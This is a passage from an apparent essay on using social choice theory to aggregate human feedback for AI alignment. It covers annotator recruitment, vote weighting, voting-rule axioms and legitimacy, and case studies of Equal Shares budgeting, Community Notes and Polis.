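The people drawn by lottery would also be screened. OpenAI chose its InstructGPT contractors partly for their agreement with its researchers, and a test like that could make a fairly drawn sample unrepresentative. A test of attention and reading comprehension would skew the sample less, though it could still exclude some groups more than others.

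Finally, assembly members hear from experts and discuss the question with one another, while annotators usually work alone. Using a fair selection algorithm to recruit a cross-section of the public doesn't by itself give those people time to think.

### Who gives feedback now?

When Conitzer and colleagues wrote their paper, researchers mostly recruited evaluators through labour marketplaces such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork, or through data-labelling firms such as Scale AI. Newer projects have recruited more people and paid more attention to who they are:

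| Project | People | Where | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | About 40 | Mostly the US and Southeast Asia | Screened by a test |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (2022) | 115 | Not recorded | None |
| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 | Born in 75 countries | Matched to the census in the UK and US |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 3,603 | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | A subset balanced on age, gender and ethnicity |
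| HUMAINE (2026) | 23,404 | UK and US | Groups by age, ethnicity and politics |

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) gives the clearest evidence of what happens when different people give the feedback. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited English speakers through Prolific, a platform for research participants, and paid them £9 an hour. They drew 300 people each from the UK and the US, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and ran 33 smaller studies in other countries. Participants talked to chatbots about subjects they chose, often controversial ones, and rated the answers of up to four models at a time. The sample still leans towards white, Western and educated people.

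The researchers ranked 21 models by their head-to-head results. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when only US participants counted, a Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. Some of this movement is probably due to chance, since random samples of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings.

In a second test, Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew a small group from the UK or US sample, let it choose the model it rated highest, and measured how well that model suited other people. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that people liked less. In the US, groups of 100 men chose worse for the population as a whole than representative groups of 100 did. Groups of 100 white participants chose slightly better for the population as a whole than the representative groups, but their choices left non-white participants worse off.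 A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would prefer the all-white group.

No electorate could have chosen a model that pleased everyone. Even the most popular model in the US was picked only 45 percent of the time when it appeared, usually alongside three others. That is well above the 25 percent expected from random choice, but people still preferred another model most of the time. Participants were also choosing between finished models from 2023. Training a new model on each group's feedback could produce larger or smaller differences.

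Recruiting a broader range of people to give feedback achieves little if the responses they choose between are all alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, who chose between responses written to express different values. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, the range of values in the models' answers matched only 41 percent of people's preferences. When a model wrote four answers independently, on average only 15 percent of the sets contained one that reflected traditional values. Asking for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60 percent.

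This affected what a model could learn. The researchers relabelled PRISM's conversations as if every annotator favoured a particular value, such as tradition, and fine-tuned models on the results. Models trained on PRISM's original responses barely changed. When the researchers used the more varied responses instead, a judge preferred the fine-tuned models' answers to the original model's about 70 to 90 percent of the time. The judge was another language model, but the result is plausible because annotators can't choose an answer they aren't shown. The team used varied responses to build Community Alignment, and paid its annotators between $28 and $90 an hour.

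*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) replaces annotators with about 500,000 artificial preferences, generated from answers to an international values survey to represent people in 20 countries. In a blind test, 176 evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan judged the resulting model's responses more representative of their national values. This is a cheap way to include countries where few people work as annotators. But the survey respondents answered questions about their values, not about chatbots, and could not object to how a computer interpreted their answers.

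### Should every vote count equally?

A rule satisfies anonymity if swapping two voters' ballots never changes the result, which most people expect of a public election.

RLHF gives equal weight to each label rather than each person. In Anthropic's data, 115 people made about 169,000 comparisons, an average of roughly 1,470 each. Someone who labels ten times as many comparisons as a colleague has about ten times the influence, which favors people who work fast or have more free time. A developer who wants to weight people equally can divide the weight of each labeler's labels by the number that labeler supplied.

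Unequal weights can also make a sample fairer. Suppose 40 percent of the public are graduates, but 80 of 100 annotators are. If 60 percent of graduates and 30 percent of non-graduates prefer response A, A wins 54 percent of the annotators' votes. Counting each graduate as half a vote and each non-graduate as three restores the public's proportions, and A's share falls to 42 percent. This violates anonymity among the annotators but treats members of the public more equally. The weighted result is also less precise, about as uncertain as one from a random sample of 50 people.

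A developer may also want to break anonymity because some people have more at stake, as when a joke targets a minority group. Suppose 5 percent of the public belong to that group and all oppose the joke, while 60 percent of everyone else finds it acceptable. If all votes count equally, the joke is approved with 57 percent of the vote. Each member of the group would need almost four votes to change the result, or almost 20 if the group made up only 1 percent.

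Voting theory provides no test of whether four votes is fair. A developer who picks the weights after seeing the votes can pick the winner, so it should choose and publish them beforehand. Kirk and colleagues recommend being open about how individuals disagreed before combining their feedback, especially where people's social positions affect their standing to define harm. If a group needs 20 votes per person to protect itself, giving it a separate right to object would probably be clearer than calling the result a vote.

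### Letting principles vote instead of people

Conitzer and colleagues also suggest that written principles could serve as voters. Each principle could rank the candidate responses, and a voting rule could combine the rankings. Philosophers of science have used the same idea to compare theories, treating virtues like simplicity as voters.

In one proposal, annotators rank responses and justify each ranking by how well the responses satisfy principles from a fixed list. The AI learns to rate responses on each principle separately, then learns how to combine the ratings. This would show which principle decided a case, whereas an ordinary reward model gives only a total score.

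*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) illustrates the difference with two prompts. In the first, a language model picks which of two texts better follows each principle, or answers "None" if a principle doesn't apply. A developer can then combine those answers using any voting rule. In the second, the model sees all the principles and picks only which text is better overall, so nobody can inspect how it weighs them.

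Equal votes are harder to justify for principles than for people because the number of principles, unlike the number of people, depends on how someone words the list. Suppose response A is more helpful and more honest than response B, but B is less harmful. A wins by two principles to one. If the author splits "avoid harm" into separate rules against insults, threats and dangerous advice, and B does better on all three, B wins by three to two.

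Learning the weights from annotators brings back the original disagreement. If half of them think honesty matters twice as much as kindness and the other half think the reverse, a single set of weights may treat honesty and kindness as equal, which neither group wanted.

There is still a democratic argument for written principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate them much more easily than the "opaque choices" of crowdworkers. Conitzer and colleagues add that people could choose the principles by an earlier vote. But *Beyond Preferences* (2026) points out that someone has to write the options for that vote, and proposes using machine learning to condense annotators' reasons and stated values into a short list of candidate principles. This would draw on more people's ideas than a list written by the developer's staff, although the software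 would determine which ideas were similar enough to merge.

Even if the vote and the list of principles were fair, the public would have approved only the principles, not how a model applies them. A developer would need to show people the model's answers before claiming that they had agreed to those too.

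## Do good axioms make an AI's values legitimate?

A developer who says the public agreed to its model's values is claiming a right to apply those values to people who disagree with them. Philosophers call such a right normative legitimacy. Perceived legitimacy is people's acceptance that a decision-maker has this right. A decision-maker can have either kind without the other. For example, a dictator may be popular without having any right to rule, and a judge may have the right to pass a sentence that the whole town rejects.

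Legitimacy also differs from correctness. Even a developer that found the true moral theory might be unable to convince everyone else, and would then be imposing it on them. A parliament, by contrast, can pass a foolish law that its opponents still have reason to obey until they can repeal it.

The broader buy-in that Conitzer and colleagues promised is perceived legitimacy. Social choice theory might also support a claim to normative legitimacy, because it specifies precisely what a fair procedure requires.

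How much legitimacy a chatbot needs depends on what it does. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, the philosophers Lazar and Manuali (2024) write that equality and authorisation matter much more for the coercive power of the state than for a chatbot's conversational norms. Someone who dislikes one chatbot's manners can switch to another, just as readers can switch newspapers, and nobody expects readers to vote on a paper's editorial line. Switching is harder when an employer, a school or a benefits office has picked the system.

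### Conditions that leave only one rule

Axioms support a claim to legitimacy most clearly when there are only two options. Suppose annotators have to choose between answers A and B. Let $v_i$ be 1 if person $i$ votes for A, −1 for B and 0 if they abstain. A rule $f$ takes everyone's votes and returns 1 if A wins, −1 if B wins and 0 for a tie. Kenneth May's theorem, introduced earlier, is about rules that give a result for every possible set of votes and meet three conditions:

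- Anonymity: swapping two people's votes never changes the result.
- Neutrality: if everyone reverses their vote, the result reverses too.
- Positive responsiveness: if A is winning or tied and someone moves towards A, then A wins.

Only majority rule qualifies:

$$f(v_1,\dots,v_n) = \operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\right).$$

To see why, suppose A has three votes and B has two. If one of A's supporters abstains, each side has two votes. If the other four voters all switched sides, each side would still have two, so anonymity requires the same result as before. But neutrality requires the result to be reversed, so it must be a tie. When the fifth person votes for A again, positive responsiveness breaks the tie in A's favour. The argument works for a majority of any size, because we can let all the surplus voters abstain and then bring them back one at a time.

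The two people who wanted B can follow this argument. To reject the result, they have to reject one of the conditions, perhaps by claiming that their votes should count for more or that B should need fewer votes to win. Sometimes they would be right. If A gives instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen and B is a refusal, many people would want A to need far more than half the votes. Requiring two-thirds for A violates neutrality, but in this case we should give up neutrality. May's theorem justifies majority rule only between options that deserve equal treatment, and somebody has to judge whether they do.

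With three or more options, no rule can meet all of Arrow's conditions, but a weaker set can still be met by exactly one rule. The economist Eric Maskin argues that independence of irrelevant alternatives is too strict because it stops a rule from responding to how strongly people feel. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, he weakens it so that the collective ranking of B and C may also depend on how many alternatives each voter places between them. Only the Borda count satisfies this weaker condition together with several other axioms. Unlike Arrow's condition, Maskin's allows the result in the earlier example with 23 voters, where B overtook C when two people moved A between them.

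Under idealised conditions, standard RLHF ranks responses by their Borda scores, so Maskin's theorem supports its ranking as well. This makes it hard to argue that the axioms give social choice a legitimacy that ordinary reward learning lacks. Developers adopted RLHF without considering these axioms, and no public authorised them to use it. A rule has the same mathematical properties no matter who chose it or why, so those properties can't give a company the right to impose the result.

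### A proof for the losing side

A developer who starts from axioms can at least explain the result to the people who lost. Cailloux and Endriss, in *Arguing about Voting Rules*, observe that theorists usually write their arguments about voting rules for experts. They devised a logical language that turns those arguments into concrete steps about particular ballots. A computer can then derive a justification for a given result, or help a group argue about which rule to use. Boixel and Endriss (2020), in *Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving*, formally model a justification as a set of axioms, which provides the normative part, and a chain of steps from those axioms to the result, which provides the explanation.

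Many of these arguments use an axiom called reinforcement. If two groups vote separately and some alternatives win in both, exactly those alternatives must win when the groups vote together. Endriss (2019), in *Justifiability of Collective Decisions*, applies it to one voter who ranks A, B, C and another who ranks A, C, B. If A wins when each votes alone, A must win when they vote together.

Nobody loses out in that result, but some people do in the colour example. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. The Borda count picks red, and the developer has to justify this to a majority who wanted blue. Besides reinforcement, the argument below assumes that the rule treats all voters alike and all colours alike, never picks a colour when there is another that everyone prefers to it, and declares a complete tie if voters split evenly on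 every pair of colours.

1. Imagine six extra voters. Two rank red, blue, green; two rank blue, green, red; and two rank green, red, blue. If we replace red with blue, blue with green and green with red throughout, we get the same six ballots back. The three colours must therefore tie.
2. By reinforcement, adding these six voters to the real five doesn't change who wins.
3. Eight of the eleven ballots form four pairs of exact opposites. Two pairs match red, green, blue with blue, green, red, and two match blue, red, green with green, red, blue. These eight voters split evenly on every pair of colours, so all three colours tie. By reinforcement, removing the eight doesn't change who wins.
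4. Three ballots remain. Two rank red, blue, green and one ranks blue, red, green. Set aside one of the ballots with red on top. On the other two, red and blue have swapped places and green is last, so red and blue tie. Red wins on the ballot we set aside. Red is the only colour that wins in both groups, so it wins overall.

Blue's supporters can check every step of the argument for red and see that it is valid. But they can also validly argue that blue should win because three of the five voters put it first. Their argument relies on an axiom called majority consistency, and the example proves that no rule can satisfy both majority consistency and the axioms in the argument for red.

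The argument is now about axioms instead of colours. This may help, because people can sometimes agree on a principle before they know which side it will favour. The proof gives blue's supporters a good reason to accept red if all five people accepted reinforcement and the other axioms in advance, but no reason otherwise.

Finding such proofs by hand is slow, so Endriss uses a program to search for them. With three alternatives and at most two voters, there are 48 possible sets of ballots. A rule assigns each of them one of seven possible sets of winners, which allows about $4 \times 10^{40}$ different rules. The program encodes the axioms as constraints, adds the assumption that the result should have been different, and looks for a contradiction. *A Graph-Based Algorithm for the Automated Justification of Collective Decisions*, by Nardi, Boixel and Endriss, presents a method that they consider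 efficient enough for practical decisions. It finds a minimal set of applications of the axioms that rules out every other result.

To follow even a minimal proof, losers may have to think about ballots that nobody cast, as they do with the one above. Some decisions can be explained more simply. The survey *Explainability in Mechanism Design* (2022) describes a way to explain the choice of a committee by imagining that voters spend money on candidates. The same method could explain a vote on a list of principles for an AI. Suppose 100 people choose ten principles, each person has one imaginary dollar, and each principle costs ten dollars. Thirty people who agree can buy three principles. Eight people whose favourite wasn't chosen can see that they were two dollars short of buying it.

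### Would the losers accept the result?

Lazar and Manuali argue that transparent procedures help keep the peace between people with conflicting interests. Someone who watched a majority vote and lost has a strong reason to accept the result. That reason is not decisive, especially for a member of a group that always loses.

In a newer alternative to explicit voting rules, a language model reads people's opinions and writes a statement meant to express their consensus. Nobody can inspect how the model reached its statement, and running it again might produce a different one. People could also try to steer it with hidden instructions. With an explicit rule, a loser who doubts the result can recompute the winner from the ballots.

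RLHF with an explicit vote has only part of this advantage. People who lose a vote can recompute its winner, but they can't work out by hand how the reward model will score a response that nobody judged, or what the chatbot will say. As the earlier example of a unanimously preferred answer showed, a model can keep giving the losing answer after training. Justifying the vote therefore justifies only what the developer aimed for, and the developer needs separate evidence about how the model behaves.

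People may also reject a result they have reason to accept, and only experiments can show how they react. *Explainability in Mechanism Design* reports that researchers have tested explanations built from axioms in ranked-choice voting. An older experiment, *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence* (2016), shows how difficult it is to find out which rule people favour. Each participant read six short stories about a committee, saw how its members had voted, and decided whether the committee should accept a conclusion, as one rule required, or declare itself undecided, as another did. The researchers point out that a few stories can reveal which principle people favour, but comparing two rules would require covering every type of vote. Similarly, thinking that red should win in the colour example doesn't amount to endorsing the Borda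 count.

High approval can also be misleading. Lazar and Manuali discuss a project in which a language model wrote statements on behalf of the participants. 84 percent of them said the statement assigned to them captured their view on abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally". But they were judging a statement chosen to represent them, not a decision that had gone against them. Lazar and Manuali suspect people would be more critical if more were at stake.

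A better test would study only people who lost a vote. Researchers could hold a vote on how a chatbot should handle a contentious subject, then randomly assign those on the losing side to see the result alone, the result with a valid justification, or the result with a justification containing a step that doesn't follow. If the valid justification raised acceptance from 50 to 60 percent, the researchers would need about 385 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase.

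If the faulty justification persuades people as well as the valid one does, they are responding to the appearance of an explanation, and a company could gain their acceptance without treating them fairly. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, list "post-rationalizing political outcomes" among the dangerous uses of AI in collective decisions, and persuasive but empty proofs would be an example. None of these works tests whether people accept an AI's values more readily when the developer has used a better voting rule, so that is still a guess.

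### Who sets the agenda?

Majority voting between two options satisfies all of May's conditions. Suppose a company announces that it will decide everything this way. In the example with 23 voters, A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. If the company starts with A against B, A wins and then loses to C. Starting with B against C makes A the final winner, and starting with C against A makes B the final winner. Whoever picks the order of the votes therefore picks the winner, even though each vote is fair.

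Leaving a question off the agenda gives the company even more control. It could hold a flawless vote on how politely its software should reject job applicants without asking whether software should reject them at all. Checking the axioms wouldn't reveal this, because they describe how a rule responds to the ballots it receives.

A vote on which answers to reward affects only one stage of an AI system's development. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) lists the decisions that the public might want to influence: whether anyone should build a system for a given use, which training data, labels, model architecture, objectives and fine-tuning to use, whether to deploy the system, and how it behaves afterwards.

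They also suggest using social choice theory at the other stages. For instance, people affected by a job-application filter could set the conditions for its release before development starts. If five groups would tolerate an error rate of at most 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 percent, the developer could adopt the median, 3 percent, to discourage groups from exaggerating. But Bachmann and colleagues warn that at the more technical stages, such as the choice of architecture, developers can easily cite feasibility as a reason to disregard public opinion.

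Their framework treats a finished AI system as a voting rule. The system receives an input $X$ and the stated preferences $P_1,\dots,P_n$ of the people it affects, and produces an output:

$$Y = f(X, P_1, \dots, P_n).$$

This makes it possible to test the system against axioms, but some of the tests are too easy. A system that ignores everybody treats everybody alike, so it satisfies anonymity. Bachmann and colleagues therefore add an axiom called participation, which requires that stating your preferences never leaves you worse off than staying silent. A system that ignores everybody satisfies this too, because stating your preferences makes no difference. Unanimity is harder to satisfy by accident, because the system fails if everyone prefers another answer it could have given.

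A series of decisions can also be unfair even if each one is fair. Suppose the same 60 percent of users outvote the same 40 percent on 100 questions. May's theorem supports majority rule on each question, so the minority loses all 100. Bachmann and colleagues point to research on proportionality over a series of decisions, under which a group with 40 percent of the people should be able to influence at least 40 percent of the decisions. To meet that standard, the developer must sometimes let the minority win a vote it would lose under majority rule. The developer has to decide whether fairness applies to each question or to all of them together, and voters may disagree about that as well.

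### Who chooses the axioms?

People could vote on the axioms, but they would need a rule for that vote. Suppose 60 percent of users want to decide matters by simple majority, and 40 percent want any change to require two thirds. If the company starts with simple majority, the 60 percent vote to keep it. If the company starts with the two-thirds rule, the 60 percent fall short of the votes needed to replace it. Either way the starting rule stays, so whoever chose it has settled the question.

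In 2005, the philosopher Franz Dietrich proposed a way around such disputes. Each person names the rule they think is right. The group then applies each person's rule to the ballots and adopts the outcome that comes up most often. This lets people who favour different rules agree on a result. But if they already know the ballots, they can choose a rule for the result it gives. In the colour example, blue's three supporters could name majority rule, red's two supporters could name the Borda count, and the vote on rules would repeat the vote on colours. People should therefore name their rules before they see the ballots.

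Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice*, find a further problem. Some people care only about whether the outcome suits the situation, while others care about which rule produced it. An attempt to satisfy both can become dishonest. Here is one of their abstract examples, applied to a chatbot that receives harmless and risky questions:

| Person | What they accept |
|---|---|
| Ana | Any rule, if the chatbot answers harmless questions and refuses risky ones |
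| Ben | Only the rule "answer everything" |
| Chloe | Only the rule "refuse everything" |

When a harmless question arrives, the company answers it and says it is following the rule "answer everything", which Ana and Ben accept. When a risky question arrives, the company refuses and cites the rule "refuse everything", which Ana and Chloe accept. Two of the three are satisfied each time. But the company's real rule is to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones, and only Ana accepts that rule. Ben and Chloe agreed because the company named a rule it would have dropped if the question had been different.

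Abramowitz and Mattei call this counterfactual deception. It is hard to catch because the question and the answer don't show what the company would have done in another case. Automatic explanations increase the danger, since a program could give each person the justification that suits them best. A developer can reduce the risk by publishing one rule and one explanation for everybody, and by letting outsiders test the rule on other cases.

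### A fair vote for bad values

Even a perfectly fair procedure can produce terrible values. In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) cite an estimate that about 30 percent of adults worldwide, and a majority in some countries, think a proper upbringing requires physical punishment. They would hold AI systems to a fixed minimum of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and allow values to vary only above it. Supporters of democracy can accept much of this, since many democracies already protect some rights from ordinary majorities. But whoever writes and interprets the minimum standard can also hold bad values, and fewer people would be in a position to correct them. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish the standard and let the people it affects challenge it. Settling those challenges would require a collective decision, as with the limits on personalised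 models.

### Who authorised the developer?

Bachmann and colleagues leave the company that controls an AI system out of the list of people whose preferences the system should combine, because the company ultimately decides what the function $f$ looks like. This is a sensible choice for a mathematical model, but it means the axioms apply to everyone except the party with the most power.

Lazar and Manuali see authorisation as one of the main things democratic procedures provide. Citizens have an equal right to take part in controlling the people who act on their behalf, and this control lets them hold those people to account. Users who answer a company's survey have no such control. If the company can discard the result, they have only given it advice, however carefully it counted their votes. The clearest test is whether the company follows a result that would cost it money.

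Revel and Pénigaud argue that a group has no collective will independent of the procedure used to find it. Different procedures can produce different reasonable pictures of what people want, much as three voting rules produced three winners from the same 23 ballots. A developer that chooses a procedure therefore helps to create the public's values rather than merely discovering them, and people can reasonably ask who gave it permission to make that choice.

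Revel and Pénigaud conclude that the results of AI-assisted consultations should guide public debate but not bind anyone. This would prevent people from treating one picture of public opinion as final, but it would also leave a company free to ignore the results. For powerful systems, it would be better to send the results to a regulator or another body that answers to the public. That body could depart from the results but would have to give its reasons and hear objections.

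Suppose two companies hold the same vote, count it with the same rule and publish the same proof for the losers. At the first company, an independent body chose the questions, hears appeals and can enforce the result. At the second, management chose the questions and can quietly drop the result next year. The axioms give both companies a fair way to get from ballots to outcome and a reason that losers can check. But only the first company can claim a right to apply the outcome to people who voted against it.

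## What have voting systems in public use shown?

Since 2023, a few cities have used a rule from voting theory to let residents divide part of the city budget. A city council has authority that a chatbot company lacks, because it can promise to follow the vote, pay for the result, and answer for it at the next election. Three online systems look more like AI training, but their methods come mainly from statistics and recommendation software. They are Community Notes, which attaches corrections to posts on X; Polis, which maps opinions in public consultations; and LMArena, which ranks chatbots.

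### Dividing a city's budget

In participatory budgeting, residents propose projects and vote on which ones the city should pay for. Most cities fund the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. Suppose ten voters have a budget of 100. Six of them approve A1 and A2, which cost 50 each, and the other four approve B, which costs 40. Under this rule, the city funds A1 and A2, and the four who approved B get nothing.

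The Method of Equal Shares instead gives each voter an equal part of the budget, here 10, to spend only on projects they voted for. A1's six supporters pay 8.33 each, which leaves them 10 in total, too little for A2. B's four supporters pay 10 each. The city funds A1 and B, and everyone gets one project. Vote counting would have given the six two projects each and the other four none, so the number of approved projects that voters receive falls from 12 to 10. Equal Shares produces somewhat less total satisfaction, but it avoids leaving a large minority with nothing.

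Yang and Scheurer (2025), in *Komitee Equal Shares*, give the general definition. Let $c_p$ be the cost of project $p$, $u_i(p)$ its value to voter $i$, and $b_i$ the money voter $i$ has left. The project is affordable at price $q$ if

$$c_p = \sum_i \min\big(q\,u_i(p),\, b_i\big).$$

At each step the city picks the project whose supporters would each pay the least per unit of value, charges them, and repeats until voters can't afford any remaining project. The organisers have to decide how to measure value. If every approved project is worth 1 to a voter, a project with 60 supporters that costs 3,000 comes before one with 100 supporters that costs 10,000, because each supporter pays 50 instead of 100. If a project's value to a voter is its total cost, the one with 100 supporters comes first.

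The rule can also leave money unspent. If B had cost 41, its four supporters would have been 1 short, and only A1 would have won. The Polish town of Wieliczka dealt with this by raising everyone's share one unit at a time and running the rule again. *Evaluation of Project Performance in Participatory Budgeting* (2023) explains that the town stopped when no further project fitted the budget, or went back a step if the winners cost too much. In the example, one step raises each voter's share to 11, and B wins.

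Theory shaped this system from the start. According to AGH University's *How to please voters*, the researchers were looking for a proportional way to elect winners and only later realised that their method suited city budgets. They could prove that it protects groups who agree with one another. However, *Fairness in Participatory Budgeting via Equality of Resources* (2022) observes that no rule can always spend an equal share of the budget on every voter, so it uses weaker axioms, such as giving people what they deserve as members of a cohesive group.

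Wieliczka was the first town to use the method, in April 2023, to spend a million złoty (about €220,000) on environmental projects. 6,586 residents voted on 64 proposals. *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* compares the outcome with what vote counting would have produced from the same ballots:

| | Equal Shares | Counting votes |
|---|---|---|
| Projects funded | 30 | 23 |
| Voters who got none of their chosen projects | 18% | 28% |
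| Average number of chosen projects funded per voter | 1.61 | 1.47 |
| Longest distance from a resident to a funded project | 3.4 km | 6.1 km |

About 660 more people got something they had voted for. The method's developers helped produce this analysis, which assumes that people would have voted the same way under either rule. Half the voters chose only one project, which limits what any rule could achieve. Among those who chose at least two, 9 percent got nothing under the method, compared with 15 percent under vote counting.

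The town could also tell supporters of losing proposals exactly why they lost. One proposal for a green lesson cost 50,000 złoty, but its supporters had only 49,998 left because they had already spent 38,700 on a more popular plan to restore green areas. The same kind of explanation, with imaginary money, suits a vote on principles for an AI, and here it worked for a real budget. Nobody seems to have measured whether it made the green lesson's supporters feel better about losing.

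The Swiss city of Aarau followed in June 2023 with a budget of 50,000 francs. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023) reports that a laboratory experiment directly informed the city's choice of ballot and voting rule. About 1,800 of the city's 22,000 residents each distributed ten points among at least three projects. Equal Shares funded 17 of the 33 projects, while choosing projects by total points would have funded seven, which were more expensive on average. *Aarau Stadtidee 2023* reports that every district got something, whereas choosing by total points would have funded only citywide and central-district projects.

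Spreading the money more widely can have greater drawbacks than it did in Wieliczka. *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (2023) recalculated 35 local budgets and found that Equal Shares made the results more equal but lowered voters' average satisfaction, because the worst-off minority gained while the majority lost. One likely reason the results differ is that the Wieliczka figure counts projects, which favors Equal Shares because it tends to fund more and cheaper ones. The Amsterdam study also considered how much the projects cost. It found the method harder to explain than vote counting, too.

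Adoption has been slow. *Election Results*, on the method's own website, lists three city elections, all from 2023. The third was in Świecie, Poland, with a budget of 1.07 million złoty. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) also mentions Assen in the Netherlands and Winterthur in Switzerland. A cultural foundation, not the city, provided the money in Winterthur. In 2025, 38 residents there considered 121 proposals and gave 378,901 francs to 43 of them. Yang and Scheurer changed the rule so that groups of residents who judged proposals against agreed goals also had money to spend. Each funded project came with a receipt showing who had paid for it.

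Such a rule is hard to apply to single prompts, because most get one answer, which can't be divided among groups of annotators in proportion to their size. The rule fits better when a developer has to choose several things at once, such as a list of ten principles. But it needs a cost for each item, and nobody can say what a principle costs the way a builder can tell a city what a playground costs. If all principles cost the same, a ban on helping with weapons uses up as much of people's money as a preference for metric units. If the costs differ, whoever sets them has a lot of influence over the list.

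### Notes that opponents agree on

Community Notes collects opinions in a way that is closer to AI training. Volunteers write notes on posts they consider misleading and rate one another's notes, so each person judges a small and uneven selection. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree both rate it helpful. In its basic form, the scoring program predicts the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ as

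$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average and $i_u$ is how generous the rater is. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the program infers from the ratings. The last term, $i_n$, is the note's appeal beyond what shared viewpoints can explain, and it must be high enough for the note to appear.

Suppose 80 raters have viewpoint +1 and 20 have viewpoint −1, the average rating is 0.5, and nobody is especially generous. Everyone in the first camp likes the first note and nobody in the second does, while 70 percent of each camp like the second note. The first note therefore has more support overall, 80 percent to 70. But fitting the first note's ratings requires $i_n + f_n = 0.5$ and $i_n - f_n = -0.5$, so $i_n$ is 0 and $f_n$ is 0.5. For the second note, $i_n$ is 0.2 and $f_n$ is 0. Ignoring the penalties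 that keep the fitted numbers small, the second note scores higher, however large the first camp is.

This technique is called matrix factorisation, and engineers know it mainly from software that recommends films and products. It protects minorities in a way that majority rule doesn't, but this depends on a statistical estimate of who belongs to which group. With Equal Shares, by contrast, a voter can check the calculations by hand.

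*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the research, reports that once a note appears on a post, reposts fall by nearly 50 percent, and replies and quotes by more than 30 percent. In earlier internal tests, users who saw notes were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or repost misleading tweets. But *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) cites an analysis that found no significant drop in engagement after Community Notes opened to the whole platform, probably because notes arrived too late.

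Both results can be true. If a post gets 80 percent of its reposts before the note appears, halving the rest prevents only 10 percent of the total. Notes do arrive late. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health posts. The median time from a misleading post to its first note was 10.4 hours, and the voting took another 7.2 hours. Of all the notes, 87.9 percent did not get enough votes for any verdict, so at most 12.1 percent can have appeared in public, and fewer if voters rejected some of them. Notes on other subjects may do better or worse.

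That figure also weakens the earlier comparison in which Community Notes and majority voting almost always agreed, because its sample contained only notes with a verdict. If the health notes are typical, the sample left out most notes.

There is less evidence about accuracy than about sharing. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) cites a study which found that notes about Covid-19 vaccines were typically of good quality. Agreement between opponents is a sensible test of a factual correction, since each side has a reason to look for mistakes the other would miss. The test can still fail if both sides share a mistake, or if one side rejects a true note because it is inconvenient. The 2025 review found that partisanship plays a central role in which posts contributors pick and how they rate notes.

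*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared people whose posts received a public note with people whose posts had a proposed note that never appeared, using more than 20 months of data up to June 2024. The corrected group did not detectably post less misleading content afterwards.

A developer could fit the same formula to annotators' ratings, as long as it recorded who gave each one, and train a model on $i_n$ instead of the average. For factual answers this might be better than a majority vote. But Community Notes can leave a post alone when raters don't agree, and that is what usually happens. A chatbot has to give the user some response, and even if it refuses, one of the camps may object to the refusal.

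### Finding statements that every group supports

In Polis, participants also write the options. They submit short statements on a subject and vote on statements by others. The software arranges the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, then compresses the table into a few dimensions and groups people who voted alike. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) explains that "group-informed consensus" means a high estimated chance of approval both inside and outside any given group.

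Polis calculates this by multiplying the groups' estimated rates of agreement. Suppose one group has 80 people and another has 20. If 95 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second agree with a statement, it has 78 percent support overall but a product of only 0.095. If 70 percent of each group agree with another statement, it has less support overall but a product of 0.49, so Polis ranks it higher. This is the Nash product applied to groups' approval instead of people's utilities. A group of five can lower a statement's score as much as a group of 5,000 can, so the rankings depend heavily on how the software draws the groups.

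The best-known success of Polis was in Taiwan, where the government had to decide how to regulate Uber after the company arrived in 2013. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) recounts that the first votes showed two opposing camps, but that several points of agreement emerged as more people took part. Audrey Tang, who led the process and later became digital minister, took those points into talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts, and new regulations followed.

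It is hard to tell how much of this was due to Polis, because nobody ran the same consultation without it. *Conversation Networks* (2025) describes the facilitated conversations as equally vital. Meetings beforehand helped people write good and varied statements, and meetings afterwards turned the ones people agreed on into practical policies. Polis's designers also drew on recommender systems, according to *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, so the Taiwanese case is at best indirect evidence for voting theory.

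Polis does show that open-ended consultation works with large numbers of people. In the biggest conversation in that study, 33,547 participants in Aufstehen, a German political movement, expressed more than two million opinions. But 26 percent of the responses came in the first 24 hours, so statements submitted after that missed them, whereas in an election every candidate is on the ballot from the start.

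A search for shared statements also doesn't help when people share none. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) acknowledges that a similar process, which looks for policies that bridge divisions, doesn't directly handle issues that require a decision but lack a consensus. In Taiwan, officials could negotiate the remaining questions. A developer could use Polis to write principles for a language model, as Anthropic has tried, but would have to settle the divisive ones some other way.

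### A leaderboard that companies learned to win

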